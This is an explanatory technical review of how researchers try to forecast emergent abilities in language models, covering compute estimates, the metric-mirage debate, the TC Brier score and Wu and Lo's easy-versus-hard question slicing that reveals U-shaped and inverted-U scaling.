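# Forecasting When Language Models Gain an Ability from Their Results on Easy and Hard Questions

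## Emergent abilities and the problem of forecasting them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Models with more parameters and more training text predict better, and the improvement follows regular curves. Scores on particular tests improve less regularly. On some tests, every model below a certain size does no better than guessing, while larger models do far better. Researchers call these abilities emergent, and since 2022 they have argued over what causes the jumps and whether anyone could predict them. One group of forecasting methods sorts a test's questions by difficulty and tracks models' scores on the easy and hard ones separately.

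### Compute, loss and accuracy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The standard estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to about six. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which typically took under 10% of the total compute in models of that time.

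The largest GPT-3 model has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. Numbers of this size are awkward to plot. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, therefore use log compute:

M = log₁₀(C / 10²¹)

For the largest GPT-3, C / 10²¹ is 314, so M is about 2.5. An increase of one in M means a tenfold increase in compute. M can be negative for small models. The smallest GPT-3, at 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, has an M of −0.65. Mixture-of-experts models run only part of the network on each token, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only their active parameters. For example, 13 billion of Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters are active. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or M ≈ 3.1.

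Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that relates this loss to compute, parameters or data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which such loss curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can fit the formula to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

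Users, though, notice performance on downstream tasks, which researchers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, so a model without the tested ability still scores about 25% when there are four options. This minimum, called the chance floor, is close to zero when a model must write out an answer that exactly matches the target.

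### A curve that stays flat and then rises

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that performance stays near random until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above random.

One of the clearest cases is MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gave it to four sizes of GPT-3:

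| GPT-3 model (parameters) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Log compute M | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 0.68 | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 1.08 | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 1.36 | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.50 | 43.9% |

Performance did not improve between the first row and the third, despite nearly five times as much compute. On older tests of common sense and language understanding, the smaller GPT-3 models already scored well above chance, and performance improved more steadily with size.

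The emergence threshold, T, is the amount of compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply. The table gives only a rough estimate of T because GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list MMLU as emerging in GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, the compute used for the first model above that gap. Wu and Lo look at 56 models from other families and choose T by eye, placing it at M = 1.5, about a tenth of that compute.

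T is not fixed for a given benchmark either. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200, on which Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 175B and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, although both had used more compute. This is possibly because PaLM's training data was better. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question sets, reached 48.9% on MMLU. Any forecast of T therefore assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones in respects other than size, such as training data and fine-tuning.

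### Why the flat part gives nothing to extrapolate

Forecasters often fit accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that leaves a floor, climbs and levels off. For a four-option test it can take this form:

A(M) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−k(M − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the climb and k its steepness. Fix k at 5 and try three midpoints, each ten times further out in compute than the last:

| Log compute M | Midpoint 2.5 | Midpoint 3.5 | Midpoint 4.5 |
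|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.08 | 25.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.36 | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2.50 | 62.5% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| 3.50 | 99.5% | 62.5% | 25.5% |

The first three rows correspond to the three small GPT-3 models. The first curve has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.7 percentage points against these models' real scores, and the other two have errors of 0.8. A horizontal line at 25.6% fits the scores better than any of the curves. Yet the compute at which the climb reaches its midpoint varies by a factor of a hundred across the three curves.

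More test questions would help in principle, but the number needed can be impractically large. Well below the midpoint, the excess over chance is roughly 0.75 × e^(k(M − m)), so with k = 5 it shrinks about 150-fold for every tenfold reduction in compute. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, and guessing on that many gives a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, which is more than the largest excess in the first three rows. Separating the first curve from the second by two standard errors at M = 1.36 would take over 100,000 questions, and separating the second from the third would take about 2.5 billion. These figures assume that the forecaster knows k, which in practice must also be fitted.

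Wu and Lo had the same problem with real data. When they fitted a sigmoid only to models below the threshold on a BIG-Bench task about analogies, they got a flat line. Earlier studies had usually avoided this by including models from above the threshold in the fit, but those models are available only after the jump has happened.

People can also misread a flat curve without fitting anything to it. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later beat chance without such a change, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, eight times GPT-3's compute.

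### Why anyone wants the threshold in advance

A developer commits the compute for a large training run before knowing what the model will be able to do. A forecast of T helps the developer decide whether the run is worth its cost if the ability is useful, and helps a safety team estimate how long it has to build tests and safeguards if the ability is dangerous. Wu and Lo mention writing malicious code as an ability to watch for. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives manipulation and spreading misinformation as examples.

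The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. A plan that ties a safeguard to a capability threshold works better if someone can estimate when a model will cross that threshold.

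Expert judgement is not an obvious substitute. Forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. More than a year before that date, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that the Chinchilla model had scored 67.6%.

### The dispute over metrics

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that models improve smoothly and that the apparent jump in ability comes from the way researchers score the answers.

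Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss. If loss per token falls smoothly, the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly. If an answer of L tokens counts as correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent (which they concede is not quite true), accuracy is about p^L. For five-token answers, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Multiple-choice grading can also make steady improvement look sudden, because a model gets no credit for putting more probability on the right option until that option overtakes the others.

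Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the outputs but changed the score from exact match to token edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn the output into the target), performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. They also enlarged the test sets and found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy, though it was too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had catalogued by hand appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The team also trained small networks to reconstruct images and found that average error fell smoothly with network size. They then created a jump by counting only the images with an error under a chosen cutoff.

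This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump, and probably did in the arithmetic tasks. However, a bigger test set helps much less with multiple-choice questions. One correct answer in ten thousand is meaningful if guessing scores zero, but on a test where guessing earns 25%, an improvement that small is lost in the random variation from lucky guesses.

Critics have replied that accuracy is what people want. Wei writes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people discover what a model can do largely by using it, and its usefulness follows the all-or-nothing score, so researchers may look for the smooth metric only after that score has jumped and they know where to look.

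Wei and colleagues had documented a more practical difficulty for forecasters before the mirage paper appeared. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the target answers improved even among models whose accuracy was near chance, but the improvement did not straightforwardly indicate the scale at which accuracy would start to rise sharply. Results on the three multiple-choice tasks suggest why. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, apparently because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, and diverged only around the scale at which accuracy rose. A smooth score can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

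Some jumps also remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a second multiple-choice benchmark, with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, just as accuracy did. Under Wu and Lo's own continuous measure, the TC Brier score, the rise stayed sharp on MMLU and an arithmetic task but became smooth on questions in Persian. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous error score, so thresholds in the scoring cannot be the whole cause.

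Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities and that their criticism applies to some of the reported ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion, that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others.

For forecasting, the dispute over the word "emergent" matters less than whether one can measure a smooth score on small models, extrapolate it to a large one, and convert the result back into accuracy. Wei left this question open in his reply. Both the extrapolation and the conversion would have to hold beyond the threshold, and he had seen no substantial evidence that they do.

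### A flat average can hide moving parts

On MMLU, the smooth score is also flat below the threshold, so changing the metric does not by itself supply a trend to extend. But a benchmark score is an average over thousands of questions, and it can stay flat while accuracy on groups of those questions changes. For example, if accuracy on half the questions rises from 30% to 40% as models grow, while accuracy on the other half falls from 20% to 10%, the benchmark score stays at 25%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists this among the ways an apparent threshold can arise, because pooling easy and hard questions hides the smoother behaviour of each group.

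Wu and Lo report offsetting trends of this kind on multiple-choice tasks with emergent abilities. Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, extrapolates the easy and hard slices separately and then recombines them. The forecaster can therefore fit curves with some shape, whereas the average was a flat line. The method still relies on extrapolation, so the split helps only if a slice's trend below the threshold constrains its trend above it.

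## Scoring each question and sorting questions by difficulty

Slice-and-Sandwich first scores each model on each question. Because accuracy gives no partial credit, Wu and Lo score the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. They average each question's scores over small models to estimate its difficulty, and average each model's scores over the questions in a slice to get the curve that they extrapolate.

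### From the Brier score to the TC Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts stated as probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, let pᵢ be the probability a model gives to option i, and let oᵢ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Then

Brier score = Σ (oᵢ − pᵢ)²

A perfect answer scores 0 and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2. An even guess among four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

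Multiplying out the squares gives 1 − 2p + Σpᵢ², where p is the probability of the right option. The last term depends on how the model spreads its probability over all the options. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), which builds a general language-modelling metric out of Brier scores, uses this term to capture the model's uncertainty. The term is unhelpful for tracking progress towards the right answer, because it can change while p stays the same. If a model gives the right option 0.44, its Brier score is 0.42 when the remaining 0.56 is spread evenly over three wrong options, and 0.63 when a single wrong option gets all of it.

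Wu and Lo pool the wrong options into one class, so that the score depends only on the probability of the right one. They also reverse the sign, so that higher is better:

TC Brier score = −(1 − p)²

p = P(right option) / (sum of P over all listed options)

P is the probability the model assigns to an option as the continuation of the prompt. "TC" stands for target-conditioned, where the target is the correct option. The score ranges from −1 to 0, and a model that splits its probability equally among four options scores −(0.75)² = −0.5625.

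Pythia is a family of open models trained on the same text. On an MMLU question about macroeconomics, its 70-million-parameter model gave the right answer a probability of 0.44, which scores −0.31. On another about reflected light, the one-billion-parameter model gave the right answer a probability of 0.18, which scores −0.67, lower than an even guess would score.

With four options, a TC Brier score above −0.25 means that the right option has more than half the probability, so the model must have chosen it. A score below −0.5625 means that some wrong option has more probability than the right one, so the model must have missed. Between those values, the pooled score is not enough to determine whether the model chose correctly. On the macroeconomics question, the small Pythia model gave 0.44 to both the right option and one wrong option, so we cannot tell from the rounded figures which of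 the two it would pick.

The TC Brier score also depends on confidence. A model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option and a model that gives every option 0.25 are both right a quarter of the time. But the first averages −0.75, because it scores −1 on the three quarters of questions it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, while the second averages −0.5625. In general, the average score over a set of questions is −[(1 − p̄)² + Var(p)], where p̄ and Var(p) are the mean and variance of p across the questions. Models that grow more confident without learning anything will therefore score lower, even though their accuracy has not changed.

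### What conditioning on the options does

A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and the listed answers receive only part of it. Conditioning discards the rest and rescales the options' shares to add up to one. The unconditioned version of the score skips this step and uses the raw probability of the right option. The two versions can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of three models answering one question:

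| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Everything else | Unconditioned score | TC Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.96 | −0.36 | Right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.64 | −0.36 | Right |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.49 | −0.44 | Wrong |

The medium model has learned that one of the listed options should come next, but it is no better than the small model at telling which one is right. The large model gives the right option more raw probability than the medium model does, but it gets the question wrong because a wrong option has gained even more. The unconditioned score therefore improves with each increase in model size, while the TC Brier score stays level and then falls.

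Wu and Lo checked which version follows accuracy more closely on three tasks: MMLU, arithmetic problems, and Persian-QA. In the table below, Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the models' scores and accuracies follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the models' rankings by score and by accuracy agree.

| Task | Pearson, unconditioned | Pearson, TC Brier | Spearman, unconditioned | Spearman, TC Brier |
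|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Persian-QA | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The TC Brier score correlates better with accuracy on every task, narrowly on MMLU and by a wide margin on Persian-QA. The correlation matters because the method must eventually convert a forecast score back into a forecast accuracy. On Persian-QA that conversion is unreliable even with the TC Brier score, since a rank correlation of 0.68 leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order.

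Conditioning also preserves the difference between a model that is guessing and one that prefers a particular wrong answer, which the method needs. On the hardest arithmetic and Persian questions, the models gave almost no probability to any of the options, so the unconditioned score was near −1. Wu and Lo point out that such a score cannot separate the two cases. The declines in score that they report in some slices depend on this difference, and they disappear on both tasks with the unconditioned score.

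### The price is a weaker link to compute

The unconditioned score has the advantage of following training compute more closely. On the arithmetic and Persian tasks, Wu and Lo found that it rose without a sharp jump and looked easier to forecast past the threshold. On MMLU, it still stayed flat and then rose steeply.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where the link between models' scores and training compute weakens. The researchers used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the models' scores with compute, and they repeated this at each step of the calculation that turns a log-probability into a right-or-wrong mark.

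On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scoring models by the log-probability of the right answer gave a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities does not change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Conditioning on the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Switching to the ordinary Brier score then made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. This ordering of the scores held in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

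The cause is how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 0.4 on the right option out of four. The model answers correctly if the other three split the remaining 0.6 evenly, but wrongly if one of them gets all of it. Even a good forecast of the right option's probability therefore does not determine whether the answer is correct. The TC Brier score has a milder form of this weakness because its denominator includes the wrong options' probabilities.

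Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these movements do not cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy and the Brier score are nonlinear. Moving 0.1 of probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer to one question but not to the next, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one. Knowing the average probability on wrong options does not help much, since the score on a question depends on its most probable wrong option.

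They also looked for patterns in the probabilities of the wrong options. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, so it might be possible to fit a trend to each wrong option of each question. But for a given probability on the right option, the probabilities on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team left open whether such trends would extrapolate.

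Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found the same trade-off when studying how to choose training data. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, up to one billion parameters, and measured how often small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at the largest size. At most small scales, the raw probability of the right answer predicted this at least as well as any other score they tried, and on five of ten tasks it beat both accuracy and scores that penalise probability on wrong answers. Once the smaller models used more than a tenth of the largest model's compute, accuracy and the conditioned probability tended to do better.

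At small scale, the total probability a model gave to all the options, including the wrong ones, predicted about as well as the probability it gave to the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how familiar a model is with the subject. If so, raw probability is so predictable partly because it reflects learning that comes before the ability to choose correctly.

Forecasting accuracy from compute requires predicting a score from compute and then predicting accuracy from that score. Wu and Lo chose a score that tracks accuracy closely and accepted that it tracks compute only loosely. They split the questions by difficulty to try to recover a usable trend between compute and the score.

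### Ranking the questions

To split the questions, Wu and Lo give each one a difficulty score. For a question q, it is the average TC Brier score over the n models whose log compute is below the emergence threshold T:

D_q = (1/n) × Σ (TC Brier score of model m on question q), over all models m with M < T

D_q records how well the small models did on a question, so a low D_q means the question is hard. The table shows the calculation for four MMLU questions, using three Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and one billion parameters. The real D_q averages over many more models, so the second-to-last column only illustrates the method. The last column gives each question's slice in Wu and Lo's full ranking.

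| Question | Probability of the right option | TC Brier scores | Average | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which product comes from cacao seeds? | 0.37, 0.71, 0.32 | −0.40, −0.08, −0.46 | −0.31 | Easiest tenth |
| Which policy reduces crowding out? | 0.44, 0.63, 0.24 | −0.31, −0.14, −0.58 | −0.34 | Easiest tenth |
| What changes when light reflects off a smooth surface? | 0.11, 0.02, 0.18 | −0.79, −0.96, −0.67 | −0.81 | Hardest tenth |
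| How many of 35 problems can a student miss and still score 80%? | 0.17, 0.04, 0.08 | −0.69, −0.92, −0.85 | −0.82 | Hardest tenth |

Wu and Lo sort the questions by D_q and cut the list into slices of equal size. They use ten slices, numbered from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), to display the trends, and three slices to make forecasts. On MMLU, each slice has roughly 1,400 questions when there are ten slices and 4,700 when there are three. Larger slices have less noisy averages but mix questions of more varied difficulty.

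Because the slices are equal in size, "easy" is relative to the benchmark. A third of the questions will land in the easy slice even if small models do badly on all of them. If small models could only guess on every question, the easy slice would consist of the questions on which their guesses were lucky.

An average also doesn't show how results change with model size. A question on which models improve with size can have the same D_q as one on which they get worse by the same amount, which is why a later method groups questions by their whole scaling curve. Because D_q weights every model equally, a family with many small models affects the ranking more than a family with one or two.

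### Difficult for whom?

Questions that are hard for small models are often easy for people. The hardest tenth of MMLU includes one that asks whether it is morally wrong to play tic-tac-toe while one's parents are asleep, or to go down a slide with no one on it. Few adults would hesitate over either, but the format may explain some of the models' difficulty, because each answer option combines verdicts on both scenarios. The easiest tenth includes a question about simplifying a long polynomial and a professional accounting question about when a project's present value justifies the investment.

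Larger studies find the same mismatch. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. They then compared these estimates with measures of difficulty that people use, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and number of reasoning steps.

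Most of the correlations with difficulty were weak or absent. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, followed by 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither correlation held on other tests. The correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *RIDE* (2025) also found that difficulty levels based on the Art of Problem Solving scale, which rates competition mathematics problems for human contestants, differed from the error rates of 35 models.

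These results support ranking questions by how well models do on them. If slices built from school grades mixed questions that are easy for models with ones that are hard for them, each slice would have much the same flat average as the whole benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds the practical point that human labels are costly to collect at scale.

However, using the same models' results to sort questions into slices and to draw each slice's curve is partly circular, and chance results can affect both. *CurveShift* (2026) avoids this in its study of progress on coding problems by using difficulty labels that people assigned before any model had attempted the problems. Another way to avoid the circularity, while still basing difficulty on model results, could be to rank the questions with one set of small models and draw the curves with another, though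 this leaves fewer models for each task.

A ranking based on small models may not suit large ones. Kordi and colleagues found some evidence that difficulty rankings carry over to new models. They tested Qwen3 models, which they hadn't used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest of ten groups of questions to the hardest. But their estimates drew on thousands of models of all sorts, while D_q uses only those below the threshold. A question might be hard for small models because they parse its format incorrectly, and become easy for any model large enough to parse it correctly.

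### The threshold has to come first

The definition of D_q contains the threshold T, so Wu and Lo had to fix T before sorting the questions. They set it at M = 1.5 for MMLU, 1.8 for arithmetic (about 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs), and 2.3 for Persian-QA (about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOPs). T also determines which models are used as training data for the forecast and which are held out to test it.

This gives the tests some hindsight, because Wu and Lo could see the whole accuracy curve, including the rise, when they decided where the flat part ended. The held-out models' answers do not enter D_q, but their accuracies helped determine which models' answers do. The effect could be large, since the models just below T are the largest in the fit and an extrapolation depends heavily on its last few points.

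A forecaster working in real time would not need to know T to calculate D_q. As long as accuracy is flat for every existing model, all of them are below T, and D_q can include them all. However, the forecaster would not know how far the largest model is below T. Wu and Lo's tests always stop right where accuracy starts to rise, which is probably the most favourable place to stop. A forecaster whose largest model is at a tenth of T has less to work with, and could not tell this from the flat average.

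### Written answers

Both steps need a list of answer options. When a model writes out its answer and a grader compares it with a target, there are no wrong options to pool or condition on. Wu and Lo made a preliminary attempt to extend their approach to one such task, word unscramble, in which the model rearranges jumbled letters into a word. The attempt failed, and their forecasts cover only multiple-choice tasks.

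The unconditioned score changes little while the probability of the target word is low. Suppose the target is three tokens long and a model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The whole word then has a probability of 0.001, and the score is −0.998. A better model that gives each token 0.3 makes the word 27 times more likely, but its score rises only to −0.947. Most questions would score close to −1, making it hard to tell difficult questions from merely unfamiliar ones. Using the logarithm of the probability would spread the scores out, but it would lose the close relation to accuracy that made the TC Brier score attractive.

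Raw probability does help on some written tasks. Magnusson and colleagues looked at two coding benchmarks that were too hard for their small models to show useful differences in accuracy. When they instead measured the probability a small model gave to a correct program, they could pick the better of two training datasets about 80% of the time. The same change barely helped on two mathematics benchmarks.

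A more recent approach replaces the single target with a full worked solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes solutions written by people or strong models, runs them through the model under study, and computes 80 scores from the probabilities that model assigns to their tokens. Using only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution worked better than using all of it. Such scores can show progress in a model that never finishes a correct solution by itself. However, they measure how well the model follows someone else's reasoning, which it may be able to do long before it can produce that reasoning itself.

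## How easy and hard questions change with scale

Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty on six benchmarks where accuracy jumps sharply. They ran 56 open models from 19 families on a 14,042-question version of MMLU and on five BIG-Bench tasks. The tasks cover arithmetic, general questions in Persian (Persian-QA), Hindu mythology (Hindu knowledge), the meaning of unusual phrases (conceptual combinations) and how two short episodes resemble each other (analogical similarity). For comparison, they added three benchmarks without a sharp jump. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing how a description of an everyday scene continues, and abstract narrative understanding involves choosing the proverb that fits a story.

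For each slice, they plotted the average TC Brier score against log compute.

### Opposite curves

On the easy slices, the score rises with compute, then falls, then rises again. The first rise and fall make up the inverted-U scaling. On the hard slices, the score falls and then rises, which is U-shaped scaling. Until compute reaches about T, the two shapes work against each other:

| Range of compute | Easy slices | Hard slices | Whole benchmark |
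|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | Rise | Fall | Flat |
| Larger models below T | Fall | Rise | Flat |
| Models above T | Rise | Rise | Rises sharply |

On this account, the benchmark score starts to rise sharply because models stop getting worse at the easy questions. Suppose half the questions are hard, and with every tenfold increase in compute, the score on the hard half rises by 0.10 while the score on the easy half falls by 0.10. The average stays the same. If the score on the easy half then starts to rise by 0.20 per tenfold increase, the average rises by 0.15, even though the hard half is still improving at the same rate.

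Part of this pattern is arithmetic. The benchmark score is the mean of equal-sized slices, so if the score is flat and one slice moves, the others must on average move the opposite way. The empirical finding is that the slices move at all, and that their direction depends on difficulty. If MMLU's ten slices had all stayed flat and then jumped at T, sorting the questions by difficulty would not have helped a forecaster.

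Arithmetic also explains some of what happens near T. Just below T, scores on the hard slices are rising and the average is flat, so scores on the easy slices must be falling. The average can then start to climb either because the easy scores stop falling or because the hard scores rise faster. Wu and Lo report that T roughly coincides with the point where performance on easy questions changes from inverse scaling back to improvement. They placed T by eye, so a more exact comparison would be difficult.

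The MMLU slices are large enough that luck in the choice of questions should matter little. A score between −1 and 0 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average over a tenth of the benchmark has a standard error of at most 0.013. Differences between the models are a bigger worry, because the 19 families had different training data and a family that supplies several of the models in one range of compute could distort the curve there. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem.

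### Two questions in one family

The Pythia models share the same training text (about 300 billion tokens), so they differ mainly in size. The table shows the three models' compute and their results on two MMLU questions from the difficulty ranking, the easy one about cacao seeds and the hard one about reflected light. As before, p is the probability of the right option.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Log compute M | Cacao: p | Cacao: score | Reflection: p | Reflection: score | Mean of the two scores |
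|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | −0.9 | 0.37 | −0.40 | 0.11 | −0.79 | −0.59 |
| 160 million | −0.5 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.46 | 0.18 | −0.67 | −0.57 |

The score on the cacao question rises by 0.31 and then falls by 0.38. On the reflection question, it falls by 0.17 and then rises by 0.29. The mean of the two changes by at most 0.07 and stays close to −0.56, the score for an even guess among four options. All three models are far below MMLU's threshold, so the example covers the first two rows of the earlier table but not the second rise on easy questions.

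Between the 160-million-parameter model and the billion-parameter model, the probability of the right option moves back towards 0.25 on both questions. It falls on the cacao question and rises on the reflection question, where it is still below 0.25. The improvement on the reflection question therefore looks less like learning and more like a weaker tendency to favour wrong answers. One could describe the 160-million-parameter model as strongly favouring certain options, which happened to be right on the cacao question and wrong on the reflection question.

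### How much the sorting itself contributes

The models whose scores vary most from question to question have the most influence on D_q. Suppose that all the small models distribute their probability over the answers at random, with no knowledge of the subject, but that mid-sized models concentrate it more than very small models or those just below T. Questions on which the mid-sized models scored well by chance would tend to land in the easy slice, and those on which they scored badly in the hard slice. The gap between the slices would be widest for the mid-sized models, so the circular sorting alone could produce a hump on easy questions and a dip on hard ones.

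This effect cannot explain the results above T. The questions were sorted without using the larger models' results, so if the slices differed only by luck, these models' scores on the easy slice should fall back towards the benchmark average, but they rise. The second rise on easy questions is therefore better supported than the hump before it, but a forecaster who only has results from models below T can see only the hump.

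Wu and Lo's results do not show how much of the hump comes from selection. With many independent models, one model's luck has little effect on D_q, but models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, and these do not average out.

### Where the pattern weakens

Wu and Lo find the same two shapes on Hindu knowledge and conceptual combinations as on MMLU. One sentence in their appendix reverses the labels for these tasks, assigning the U to the easy questions and the inverted U to the hard ones. This is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the main text and the next sentence.

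The analogical similarity task is an exception. Performance on its easy questions does not turn upwards at the threshold T, so a benchmark score can evidently start to rise sharply without that turn. A forecaster who used the turn to locate T would misplace the threshold on this task.

ARC, HellaSwag and abstract narrative understanding do not show the opposing shapes. This fits the explanation, since results on these benchmarks have no flat stretch. Opposing shapes would be a useful warning of a coming jump if this contrast held in general, but nine benchmarks are too few to establish that, especially since Wu and Lo chose six of them because performance on them was already known to jump.

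The shapes of the curves also depend on which score is plotted. When Wu and Lo plotted plain accuracy, the upturn on the hard slices faded. On the reflection question, for example, all three Pythia models gave the right option less than a quarter of the probability, so all three got it wrong. Accuracy stayed at zero while the TC Brier score fell and then recovered. Much of the improvement on hard questions below T may likewise come from models becoming less confident in wrong answers without yet choosing the right ones.

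The choice between the conditioned and unconditioned scores also matters, because the declines on arithmetic and Persian-QA appear only with the conditioned score. On these two tasks, the shapes therefore describe how models divide probability among the listed answers, and someone who tracked only the probability of the right answer would not see them.

### Dips in vision-language models

Studies from 2026 have looked for similar changes in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by testing whether performance on parts of a benchmark can get worse while the total improves. They do not repeat Wu and Lo's experiment, because they group the questions differently and measure scale by model size or the amount of visual input.

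Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks to 19 models in four families. They grouped the questions by the benchmarks' own subtasks, which divide them by topic or skill instead of difficulty. For each pair of models in a family, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right. They recorded inverse scaling when the smaller model led by at least five questions on a subtask with at least 20.

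Accuracy declined in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. These declines came from 171 curves, each showing one family's accuracy on one subtask, and 87% of those curves rose in some places and fell in others. Steady decline was therefore rare even among these curves, though the 87% does not apply to subtasks in general, because only curves containing a decline were included. Most of the remaining 13% came from Molmo 2, one of the four families, which has only two sizes, so its curves cannot both rise and fall.

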